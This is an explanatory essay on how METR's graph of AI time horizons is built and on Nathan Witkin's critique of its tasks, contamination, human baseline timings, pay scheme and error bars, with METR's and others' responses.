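# Nathan Witkin's critique of METR's long-task graph

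## How METR's graph is made

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. Its best-known work is a graph that plots the length of the software tasks each leading AI model can complete against the model's release date. Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task. When METR first published the graph, in March 2025, it showed that this length had doubled about every seven months over six years. In January 2026 Nathan Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph*, an essay for the publication Transformer, that the tasks and human timings behind the graph are too flawed to show how fast AI is improving. Judging that argument requires knowing how METR turns a set of timed tasks into a point on the graph, and the points into a growth rate.

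### Why human time

The usual way to track AI progress is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems on which models get a score. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, one of the METR researchers behind the graph, explained that a benchmark's problems tend to be about equally hard, so models start near zero, improve, and eventually reach the top, where the score stops being informative. Comparing a 2019 model with a 2025 model therefore requires using an easy benchmark and a hard one, and guessing how much harder the second is. METR wanted a graph with a single vertical axis that could cover both models.

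Duration can serve as that axis because picking a file and writing a day's worth of code can both be measured in the same units of time. Rein was also puzzled that by 2025 models could solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that very few people can solve, yet often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. Ranking problems by how few people can solve them does not explain this pattern. METR's launch post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), offered the explanation that AI agents often seem to have the knowledge for each step but to fail at stringing many steps together. The time that an already competent person needs is a rough stand-in for the number of steps, though Rein did not want to over-claim and called the idea of counting actions "mushy".

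METR draws its tasks from software because it worries most about AI that can do AI research or break into computers, because developers train their models hardest on such work, and because a program can check the answers.

### Tasks, people and runs

The original suite, TH1.0, has 170 tasks in three sets. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe them in a paper with the same title as the launch post.

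SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) consists of 66 single-step questions that take a person between one and thirty seconds. One lists four files, including "credentials.txt", and asks which most likely contains a password. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 97 tasks that take between one minute and about thirty hours. A typical one, which takes 56 minutes, asks for a Python script that converts data from one format to another. The solver has to infer the conversion rules from example files. The seven RE-Bench tasks are AI research problems that take eight hours each. In one, the solver gets a language model whose embeddings (the numbers it uses to represent pieces of text) are in scrambled order, and has to recover as much of the model's original performance as possible.

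METR added the very short SWAA questions so that it could measure GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's models of 2019 and 2020, which fail every task longer than a minute. Without these questions, the graph would have begun in 2023.

Each HCAST or RE-Bench task comes with instructions, any files the solver needs, and a program that scores the result. When scores vary by degree, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance and counts anything below it as failure. Automatic scoring keeps the test cheap and consistent, but it excludes a good deal of ordinary work. To help gauge the difference, METR gave these tasks a messiness score, which counts how many of 16 features typical of hard real-world work a task has, such as an environment that changes while the solver is working. METR also keeps most of the tasks private to limit contamination, which is the presence of a test task or its solution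 in a model's training data.

METR pays people, called baseliners, to attempt tasks so that it can measure how long the tasks take humans. Each timed attempt is a baseline. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours, mostly from professionals in software, machine learning and security. They kept the successful attempts on each task and took the geometric mean of the times, which for three people means multiplying the three times and taking the cube root. If the three need 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is about 76 minutes, against an ordinary average of 110, so one slow worker moves the figure less. On RE-Bench, everyone instead had eight hours to do as well as possible, so METR fixed the time at eight hours and took the success threshold from the average score. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR had no usable successes, so its researchers estimated the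 time. A task's human time is the final figure, whichever method produced it.

Then the models attempt the same tasks. A language model by itself only produces text, so METR runs it inside a scaffold, a program that carries out the commands the model writes and feeds back the results. A model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so METR ran each model about eight times on each task. The first version of the paper covered 13 models, from GPT-2 to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

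### The success curve

For each model METR now has a long list of tasks, each with a human time and a success rate. Success falls as human time rises, and METR summarises the fall with a logistic curve. The curve is simplest in terms of log-odds. If a model succeeds with probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis by two statisticians at Berkeley, METR's assumption is:

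log-odds of success = a − b · log₂(human time)

The fitting procedure finds the a and b that best match each model's record. It gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones, so that a dozen crossword puzzles do not count as a dozen separate pieces of evidence. With time in minutes, a is the model's log-odds of success on a one-minute task, because log₂(1) is zero. Each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds by b.

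A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take on tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. At 50%, the log-odds of success are zero, so a = b · log₂(human time), and the horizon is 2^(a/b).

Take an invented model with a = 3.6 and b = 0.6. Its horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes, and its predicted record looks like this:

| Human time | Log-odds | Predicted success |
| --- | --- | --- |
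| 1 minute | 3.6 | 97% |
| 4 minutes | 2.4 | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | −1.2 | 23% |

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Setting 3.6 − 0.6 · log₂(human time) equal to 1.39 gives a human time of about 13 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. The drop is large because the curve is shallow. Halving a task's length adds only 0.6 to the log-odds, so gaining 1.39 takes about 2.3 halvings, which divide the length by five. A model with a steeper curve (b = 1.2) and the same 64-minute 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 29 minutes. The real models in the 2025 paper had 80% horizons roughly a fifth of their 50% horizons, as in the shallow case.

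The values of a and b determine both numbers, so the 80% horizon is not really a second measurement. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, makes this point in METR (2026), a January note on the method's limits. He adds that better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% figure. Extending the invented curve to 99% success would give a horizon of 19 seconds, which is not credible. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty tasks.

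The method adapts item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, which estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. METR instead bases each task's difficulty on how long it takes people and estimates only the ability, which gives the vertical axis a unit anyone can understand. A horizon is therefore only as meaningful as the link between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for an AI. This is a question of construct validity, or whether a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Nguyen and Fithian find that the link is far from a straight line for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes, and the choice of curve has mattered more as models have reached the top of the suite. METR (2026) reports that when it corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in early 2026, some recent 50% horizons fell by up to 20%,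 while older ones moved less.

### The trend in 2025

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, with the horizon on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling has the same height and exponential growth is a straight line. The slope of the best-fitting line gives the doubling time, which is the number of months the frontier time horizon takes to double. METR doesn't use release dates to fit the success curves, so the procedure doesn't force the points to rise steadily, or at all.

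The horizons rose steadily, and Kwa and colleagues first reported that they had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. They later revised the figure to 207 days. The interval comes from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by recomputing a result on many random resamples of the data, here 10,000 draws of task families, tasks and runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. In the version for the NeurIPS conference later that year, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes.

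Two of the latest models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were above the long-run trend line. A fit to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 104 days, but Kwa and colleagues had too few models to tell a change of pace from noise. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) described a possible acceleration to a doubling every four months. After these 2025 results, METR moved to a suite of 228 tasks, TH1.1, in January 2026 and to another, TH2, in November 2026. That same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure".

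METR has always trusted the slope more than the individual points. An unusually easy sample of tasks would raise all the models' horizons together and leave the slope about the same. The individual estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

Forecasts also depend on the slope. Kwa and colleagues estimated when the 50% horizon would reach a working month, which they set at 167 hours. Getting there from 59 minutes takes about 7.4 doublings, which at seven months each puts the date in the middle of 2029; their own range was late 2028 to early 2031. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, reaching a month would take 3.3 more doublings, or about two more years, which is why METR could describe such forecasts as fairly robust even to large measurement errors.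 The forecasts are much less robust to an error in the growth rate. If the true doubling time were fourteen months, the wait would double, from a little over four years to more than eight.

### What a horizon does not mean

The two hours in a model's two-hour horizon refer to how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to the explanatory notes to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its measurements. Combining many small jobs doesn't lengthen a horizon either. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR has in mind something closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier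 ones.

A model also won't necessarily succeed at half of the jobs shorter than its horizon, because the 50% is an average over METR's own tasks and success varies widely among them. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A user with a particular two-hour job does not know in advance which of these groups it falls into.

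METR's baseliners start a task without prior knowledge of the project, so their times are comparable to those of a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the project may need far less time. Kwa gives 98% as an example of the success rate that critical or hard-to-check work can require before it is worth delegating. Kwa also warns that doubling the time horizon does not double automation, because a more capable model may need help less often, but its failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

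### How the graph came to matter

Forecasters started using METR's graph immediately. In the week of publication, the writer Benjamin Todd called it "perhaps the most important single piece of evidence for short timelines", meaning forecasts in which human-level AI arrives within a few years. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, judged the year's progress by METR's doubling times, which he estimated had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He wrote that very fast progress might have produced an eight-hour horizon by then, which had not happened. Horizon growth is also an input to the AI Futures group's timelines model. According to Kwa, the assumption about how fast this growth accelerates can by itself move the model's date for an "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050.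 In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026), a critic of these forecasts, still counts extrapolations of METR's graph among the influential ones.

Nguyen and Fithian note that the *New York Times* has called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" and compared the graph to Moore's law, the long-running doubling in the number of transistors on a chip. They also say the graph helped bring about calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders, before the idea became front-page news in the summer of 2026.

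Some of METR's own staff thought the enthusiasm was excessive. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes one of them, Sydney Von Arx, as telling *MIT Technology Review* that "people are reading too much into the graph". Von Arx was talking about how others interpret the measurements, whereas Witkin disputes the measurements themselves.

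## What Witkin argues and how far the claim goes

Nathan Witkin is a research scientist at the Tech and Society Lab, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's research group at New York University's business school. The lab studies the social and psychological effects of new technology. Much of Witkin's case against METR's graph concerns which people METR timed on its tasks and how it paid them, and he judges both by the sampling standards of the social sciences.

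Witkin first published the essay on his Substack, Arachne. Transformer ran an edited version on 20 January 2026, according to *The METR's Running*, a reading list for a discussion session about the graph. METR had not commented by then, but readers of the Substack version had, and Witkin answers them in the edited one. Many said that if all the human times were wrong in the same way, the growth rate would still be right. Others thought METR's confidence intervals already covered the problem. His answers supply the last two premises of his argument.

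### The argument

Witkin does not number his points, but they amount to five premises and a conclusion.

1. The tasks are unrealistic. METR admits this, and Witkin quotes its own list of five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. He infers that the models' results on the messier half of the tasks, where none succeeded more than 30% of the time, should have been the headline.
2. Many tasks are contaminated. METR had disclosed that about a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin checked which task families had reached the graph and concluded that almost two-thirds of its HCAST tasks carry some risk. He infers that this raised the models' scores, and raised them unevenly.
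3. The human timings are bad. The facts are METR's own: it had few baselines per task, recruited mainly through its staff's contacts, paid by the hour, and found its own engineers 5 to 18 times as fast as baseliners on one set of problems. Witkin infers that the human times are too long, and the horizons with them.
4. The errors vary with task length. This is inference. Nobody can save much time on a one-minute task, but a specialist might finish a long one far sooner than METR's baseliners did. If so, METR exaggerates the long tasks most, and the true growth is slower.
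5. The error bars leave out the uncertainty in the human times. METR's bootstrap does take those times as given. Witkin infers that intervals for the human times would be "enormous".

Witkin argues that it is "impossible to draw meaningful conclusions" from the graph, and that people should look for better information instead of trying to correct it.

Nearly all the facts here come from METR, and Witkin's only new data is the contamination count. His argument therefore depends mostly on its inferences, especially the claim that the errors vary with task length, since a uniform error would leave the doubling time unchanged. Witkin is most tentative about this claim. He writes that a better sample "could have the effect of compressing" the range of times and that long tasks "may turn out much shorter". Yet he doesn't hedge his conclusion, which uses the word "impossible". To justify that word,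 he would have to show that the errors are large, and he doesn't estimate how much they change the doubling time.

Witkin also overreaches on the error bars. He calls the resamplings "minor", but a bootstrap draw of task families leaves out more than a third of them on average. He also argues that METR could not calculate proper intervals for the human times, because the sample is biased and the same people attempted several tasks. He is right that no interval can correct for sampling the wrong population, but repeated attempts by one person are a routine statistical problem that an analyst can handle by resampling people instead of attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, has since carried uncertainty in the human times through to the doubling time, which moved by less than 10%.

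### Unreliable, or worthless?

Witkin argues for a modest claim and an extreme one, and the essay moves between them without much warning.

Witkin's modest claim is that the horizons are unreliable. In his example, a task takes a typical baseliner five hours and a better-placed engineer one. Anyone who reads in METR's results that a model can do five-hour tasks will then overrate it as a substitute for that engineer. METR accepts much of this. It states on the results page it opened in February 2026 that its human times "likely overestimate" how long an expert needs.

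Witkin's most extreme claim is that the graph should change nobody's mind. That claim matters to forecasters such as the AI Futures Project, which he quotes as calling METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available" for extrapolating to very capable AI. Near the start he writes that the suite reveals "almost nothing" about whether AI will replace much of the knowledge workforce or bring about an age of abundance. In the next sentence he doubts that it reveals anything of substance. A reader could easily accept the first claim and reject the second, since a graph could track progress on software tests accurately and still be a poor guide to the labour market.

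One commenter on the essay in Transformer accepted the modest claim but rejected the extreme one. The commenter agreed that it was "silly" to read absolute levels of ability off the graph, but thought that people cared about it because the points form a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The commenter allowed that some pattern of wrong durations could produce a false straight line, but thought such a pattern would be hard to find. This is a good reply if the timing errors are random, but a weaker one to Witkin's point about long tasks, because an error that grows smoothly with task length would change the line's slope and leave it straight.

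### The zero update

Another commenter objected to Witkin's statement that the graph "cannot be saved". The commenter wrote that the graph clearly contained some signal, so people should update on it at least a little, and that the useful question was how far the signal carried over to other claims. The commenter suggested that Witkin write down predictions, such as how long a differently paid group of baseliners would take, and bring them to METR or to a group willing to repeat the study.

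In his reply on Transformer, Witkin wrote that he was "in fact claiming that the proper update is zero". He did not deny that there was a signal, but thought there was so much noise that any update would be no better than a coin-flip. He made one exception, saying that someone who doubted AI was improving at software engineering at all could safely conclude that it was, though he didn't think such people still existed. He told another reader that the graph was "decent evidence" of improvement, but that he saw no way to tell from it how much or how fast AI was improving. He also dismissed similar trends on other benchmarks because he thought they shared the same faults. He said he would consider writing some predictions, but he was busy and made no promises.

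Witkin can call the graph decent evidence that AI is improving at all and still ignore it, because he thinks everyone is already almost certain of that. Suppose the graph is ten times as likely to look the way it does if AI is improving at software as if it is not. Someone who began 50% confident that AI is improving should move to 91%, while someone who began at 99.9% should move only to 99.99%, which makes no practical difference.

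The two positions are harder to reconcile on the question of speed. Evidence against no growth is also evidence against growth too slow to tell apart from none, such as one doubling every fifty years. So the graph must provide some evidence about speed, except to someone who has already ruled out very slow growth on other grounds. Witkin could answer that everybody has. His claim would then be that the graph cannot help anyone choose between the rates still in dispute, such as a doubling every four months or every fourteen. That is reasonable, and it may be what he means, but whether it is true depends on the size of the errors.

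Another problem with the coin-flip comparison is that the errors Witkin alleges bias the graph in one direction. He argues that contamination makes the models look better than they are, that slow baseliners lengthen the horizons, and that a better sample would probably show slower growth. A reader who accepts these arguments should treat the seven-month doubling time as probably too short, rather than dismiss it, and take the graph as a rough upper limit on the speed of progress. Witkin does say that the flaws are "probably compounding in unpredictable ways", which would support the comparison, but only if he gives up some confidence about the direction of the bias.

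### How METR announced the graph

Witkin is harshest about METR's publicity. METR (2025) opened its launch thread on X by announcing "a kind of 'Moore's Law for AI agents'", with the length of tasks that AIs can do doubling about every seven months. The opening post mentions neither software nor the 50% success rate. Witkin calls the phrasing "ridiculous" and a clear case of misleading science communication, and he says nothing in the rest of the thread improves it. In his view, METR measured only whether AI can sometimes complete contrived software tasks, and should not have generalised about "humans" from a few of its own contacts.

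The rest of the thread makes it somewhat better. Two posts later METR specifies that the tasks are software tasks, and after that it explains the 50% threshold. It also writes of "skilled humans", so the charge that it generalised to the whole species is unfair. But the thread doesn't mention how few people METR timed on each task or how far the tasks are from ordinary work. METR also cites a small experiment on its own pull requests (proposed changes to its code) as consistent with its other results, but leaves out that its engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the baseliners in that experiment, which is an especially awkward omission. Witkin is wrong to write that METR ran the test "quietly", since METR advertised it, though without the finding that he considers most damaging.

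The launch post is also bolder than the research paper. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* forecasts in its abstract that AI will automate many month-long software tasks within five years if "these results generalize to real-world software tasks". METR left out that condition in the summary at the top of its launch post, where it predicted agents that could do a large fraction of days- or weeks-long software tasks "in under five years". Further down, it wrote that two to four more years of the trend would produce "generalist autonomous agents" capable of a wide range of week-long tasks, without limiting the claim to software. But it also said plainly that the best agents of the day could not carry out substantive projects by themselves. The version that Witkin quotes from METR's website, updated in December 2025, has the more cautious "in under a decade", which he considers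 barely an improvement.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had criticized the graph before Witkin, in a 2025 post titled *The latest AI scaling graph*. They praised the technical report as mostly responsible but accused METR of dropping the report's qualifications in its blog and tweets. They also admired the tasks, which Witkin calls contrived. Their main objection was to the vertical axis, because they did not believe that the time a task takes a human tracks how difficult it is for an AI.

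### Kwa's note

On 22 January 2026, two days after the essay ran, METR published the note by Thomas Kwa on the limits of the method. Kwa mentions "various criticisms" of the work but names no critic, and nothing in the note shows that he had read Witkin. He aims the note at people who overstate the precision of the horizons or draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

He concedes that he has "no idea" whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5, that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners, and that even the tasks people did attempt have few baselines each. He also concedes that METR mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in a year or two, which could bias the selection. On realism he goes further than Witkin. He argues that AI companies can train their models on anything a program can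 grade, so to avoid overstating real-world performance at all, a gradable task would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, "which is hard". He also admits that METR did "the least work we could to establish a sufficiently robust result", because making tasks and timing people were both so expensive.

One point in Kwa's note counts against Witkin's critique. METR leaves failed baselines out of its human times, although a person who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. Counting those attempts would increase both the estimated task lengths and the time horizons. Kwa does not address Witkin's criticisms about hourly pay, recruitment through staff contacts or tasks with public solutions.

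He still believes that the horizon doubles every six to seven months over the long run, and that it will reach one working month around 2030. He considers these the most important numbers in the paper, and the exact horizon of any one model unimportant. Because the task lengths differ by a factor of roughly 10,000, he argues, even timing errors that depend on task length would not change the doubling time much. Witkin's extreme claim requires such errors to change it substantially.

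Kwa does pass on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, and METR's estimates for them could be consistently too high or too low. Such an error would be a bigger problem for forecasts based on the recent four-month doubling time than for those based on the trend since 2019.

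## Who was timed, how they were paid, and how fast experts were

Witkin considers contamination a minor fault compared with the human timings. In his Transformer essay, he calls the baselines "awful" and says he is almost certain that they make the human times too long. Most of the evidence on this comes from METR's appendices, and some of it suggests the opposite.

### The baseliners

METR took most of its human times from an earlier project, in which Rein and colleagues built HCAST. According to the passages Witkin quotes from their paper, 140 people made 563 attempts at HCAST tasks, about four each. METR found these people mainly through its employees' professional contacts. They typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities.

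The graph uses only some of those attempts. In an appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR counts about 460 attempts at the 97 HCAST tasks in its suite, and 286 of those attempts succeeded. Witkin divides 286 by 97 to get about three successes per task. But the 97 include the 21 tasks with only estimated times, so the others average between three and four. Some must have had only one, since one of METR's robustness checks excludes tasks with fewer than two.

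Timing three or four people gives only a rough estimate of a task's length. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis implies that people's times on the same task typically differ by a factor of about 2.3. If that is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, three successful baselines with a geometric mean of one hour leave a 95% interval from about 23 minutes to more than two and a half hours, so "enormous" is a fair word for the uncertainty on a single task. Over dozens of tasks, the choice of people matters more than their number, because random errors partly cancel and a consistent bias doesn't.

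Witkin objects that METR's contacts don't represent all software engineers, but whether they were the wrong people to time depends on whom METR wanted. Rein said on AXRP that timing random people off the street would tell us little because they don't do this kind of work, and that he wanted people with a reasonable amount of expertise in each area. Recruiting through friends and colleagues can yield people with more or less expertise than that. METR believes its baseliners are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the human times too short, but Rein and colleagues concede that people sometimes got tasks "only loosely aligned" with their expertise, which would make the times too long. Neither effect is quantified, so the recruitment alone doesn't establish that the times are inflated.

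The human times for the shortest tasks, the SWAA questions, come from METR's own employees, who answered them three or four times each in a web app built for precise timing. These times cover only reading the question and choosing an answer. Most of the human times for longer tasks come from contractors, and the times for HCAST tasks also include reading the instructions and working out how to submit.

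### What the pay scheme rewarded

Witkin finds the hourly pay "bizarre", since the people whose speed METR wanted to measure earned more by being slow. According to the HCAST paper, as Witkin quotes it, METR paid $50 to $100 an hour, but it also paid bonuses for success and speed. Anyone who succeeded got half their hourly rate times the average time all baseliners spent on the task. The fastest person got a further bonus of the full hourly rate times the same average.

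Suppose METR pays $75 an hour and three people succeed, in two, four and six hours. Their average is four hours, so the success bonus is $150 and the speed bonus is $300.

| Time taken | Hourly pay | Success bonus | Speed bonus | Total | Total per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | $150 | $150 | $300 | $600 | $300 |
| 4 hours | $300 | $150 | none | $450 | $112.50 |
| 6 hours | $450 | $150 | none | $600 | $100 |

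The slowest person earns as much as the fastest and $150 more than the one in the middle, which supports Witkin. But the fastest person earns three times as much per hour and has four hours left over. Whether working slowly earns someone more depends on what they could do with those four hours. Someone with no other paid work makes more money by working longer, but someone with another METR task waiting can earn the same $75 an hour on that, with a new chance at both bonuses.

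The bonuses also change what a person gains by deliberately working slowly. If the fastest person had stretched the job to six hours, they would have lost the speed bonus and earned $650, only $50 more for four more hours of work. They would have earned about $825 by finishing just ahead of the four-hour person, but nobody knew the others' times.

The temptation to take longer is stronger for someone who has no hope of being fastest. Each extra hour earns them $87.50, with $75 in wages and $12.50 because a slower time raises the average used to set the success bonus. But a new task would probably pay better. About 62% of attempts succeeded, so a person of average speed could expect around $98 an hour from one, not counting any speed bonus. A typical successful person had about a one in three or four chance of that bonus, since each task had three or four successes, though Witkin considers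 it too unlikely to matter.

So the size of the problem depends on whether METR's contractors could get more work, and METR's account suggests that they could. According to METR, the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to tasks with higher expected earnings. Witkin infers nearly the opposite from the same scheme. The incentive METR describes would shorten the human times, because the people who gave up were often the ones who would have taken longest.

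Still, METR gives no count of how often this happened, and people made only about four attempts each, so some may have run out of suitable tasks. METR also says it asked people to work as quickly as possible, and it recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. A reviewer might spot idling in the recordings but would have trouble telling slow work from careful work. Witkin could be right that hourly pay lengthened some of the times. To find out, METR would have to time similar groups under different pay schemes.

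### Fifty recordings

METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also found that people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (a way of redirecting network traffic). Witkin calls both findings strong evidence that the times are inflated.

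Witkin has a good case for the short tasks. If half of a ten-minute task is spent reading the instructions, an engineer who already understood the assignment would need only five minutes. METR warns that its times for short tasks may be hard to interpret for this reason. The effect should be much smaller on long tasks, because HCAST instructions are rarely longer than a few paragraphs.

The time spent recalling information is weaker evidence. Engineers look things up at work too, and METR had no figure for how much time they spend doing so on an ordinary working day. Even if all of that time were inflation, removing it would cut a five-hour task by a quarter, to three hours and 45 minutes, whereas the better-placed engineer in Witkin's example finishes the task in one hour.

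METR describes this exercise as a small survey. It doesn't explain how it chose the 50 recordings or break the results down further, so the percentages are best treated as rough impressions.

### Maintainers and contractors

In its other internal check, which Witkin cites, METR took five recent issues (requests for a fix or a change) from one of its own code repositories and split one in two. It recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to resolve them and had outside baseliners attempt some of the same issues. Maintainers then graded the results as they would a colleague's work, giving 1 to a change they could accept as it was, 0.75 to one with only trivial flaws, 0.25 to one that needed small corrections first, and 0 to one that needed a fundamental rewrite.

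METR has a contractor's time for four of the six resulting issues:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A file-not-found error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| Part of the issue that METR split | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| Comments in ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |
| A change to the bootstrap | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min | 0.25 |

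The claim that maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast therefore rests on four timings. One is for work that the maintainers could not yet accept, so finishing it would have taken the contractor longer than 113 minutes. Another is for a slightly different version of the issue. The maintainers' times are all multiples of five minutes and look rounded, and rounding can change the ratio a lot for such short jobs. For the file-not-found error, the ratio would be 27 if the maintainer really took three minutes and 12 if the maintainer took seven.

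Contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than maintainers, a difference that varies much less than the ratio does. It was only slightly larger for the 20-minute issue than for the five-minute ones. The extra time looks like time spent getting to know unfamiliar code, which a person does once per job. If it stayed at about an hour and a half, a contractor would need five hours for an issue that took a maintainer three and a half, a ratio of only 1.4. Four timings are too few to show that it would stay the same, and there is no contractor time for the one long issue, which took a maintainer almost four hours.

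METR found a similar pattern when it tested a few tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from public software projects. Each issue comes with an estimate of how long it would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, about eight times the 3.9 minutes that METR assigned to tasks in this group. On two tasks estimated at one to four hours, which METR counted as two hours, the average was about 2 hours and 12 minutes. So lack of familiarity seems to inflate times far more on short tasks than on long ones, the reverse of what Witkin's argument about growth requires. But six tasks are not many, and the estimates could be wrong.

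Unlike Witkin, METR concluded from the maintainer comparison that a time horizon corresponds better to the work of a "low-context" human, someone who doesn't know the project, than to that of an insider. It had also run GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on its issues, and they did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would. In about 30 runs, the models never managed to add the comments to the ten Python files, which a maintainer could do in less than five minutes, though they regularly succeeded at another very short job for a maintainer, adding a missing step that creates a folder.

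The models and the contractors also struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools and methods, and asked questions like "what is DVC?" (it is a program for managing data). The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

Witkin attributes the gap to relevant expertise. That is partly true, but the maintainers also knew this particular code. Hardly anyone has a comparable advantage on HCAST, because METR designed those tasks to need little outside context. Applying a factor of 5 to 18 to the HCAST times would therefore be a mistake. A specialist would probably still beat METR's baseliners on many of the tasks, but neither of METR's checks measures by how much.

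### Which human is the fair comparison?

Contractors are the natural comparison for the models because both start without knowing the project. They also get the same instructions and work in the same environment. If METR had timed insiders on their own code, the humans would have had information that the models lacked.

However, an employer considering replacing an insider needs the insider's time, which can be very different. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review a solution. A model that added those comments correctly would have saved a maintainer only a minute or two, although the human time for the job was 93 minutes. Witkin quotes, in support, the HCAST paper's remark that people at work mostly attempt tasks they and their employers are confident they can do.

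*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* takes this objection further, though it praises the study as an excellent pilot. Most software development takes place in large projects that people have had time to learn, so the critique argues that METR should have concluded from its own comparison that it was measuring the wrong thing. METR had tried to make the contest fair by choosing tasks that need little context. The critique instead recommends using tasks that need as much context as an ordinary programming job, and timing people who already have it.

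That would better test whether AI can replace experienced staff, but it would be a poor way to compare a model with a freelancer on a new project, or with someone trying to break into an unfamiliar computer system, an ability METR worries about. METR would also have to decide how much of the insiders' knowledge to give the model, and in what form. I don't think either comparison is correct in general, and METR's is reasonable for self-contained tasks.

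### The attempts METR left out

Witkin says little about the parts of METR's method that make the human times too short. The most important is that METR used only successful attempts. More than a third of the roughly 460 HCAST attempts failed, and the success rate on the longer tasks was often below half.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* illustrates this effect with two hypothetical tasks. One takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and the other anywhere from 1 to 100, with every time in each range equally likely. METR effectively stopped most attempts at eight hours. Among people who finish by then, the average is four and a half hours on both tasks, but the true averages are five and a half hours and about fifty. Within eight hours, 78% of people finish the first task and only 7% finish the second, and METR's human times don't account for these completion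 rates.

METR ignored the failed attempts because many people seemed to fail through lack of the right expertise, boredom or interruptions, which are poor evidence of how long the task takes a suitable person. Rein would have liked to include the failures by using survival analysis, a method from medical research for patients who leave a trial before its outcome is known, but he thought METR would need more people per task to do it well. The usual version of the method also assumes that people who quit would have needed about as long as those who kept going. That is plausible for someone who was bored, but probably too short for someone who was hopelessly stuck.

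METR acknowledges that leaving out failed attempts affects long tasks most and may lead it to underrate the models. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for these failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

The failures also show how hard the tasks were for the people METR hired. When METR fitted its success curve to the baseliners, their 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half, although it paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers this figure artificially low because the pay scheme gave people reasons to quit. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using the human success rates anyway, on the grounds that an imperfect comparison with people is more informative than holding models to a fixed 50% at every task length. Neither view helps Witkin much, because the successful times leave out slow workers if the baseliners quit too readily, and understate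 the tasks' difficulty if they tried hard.

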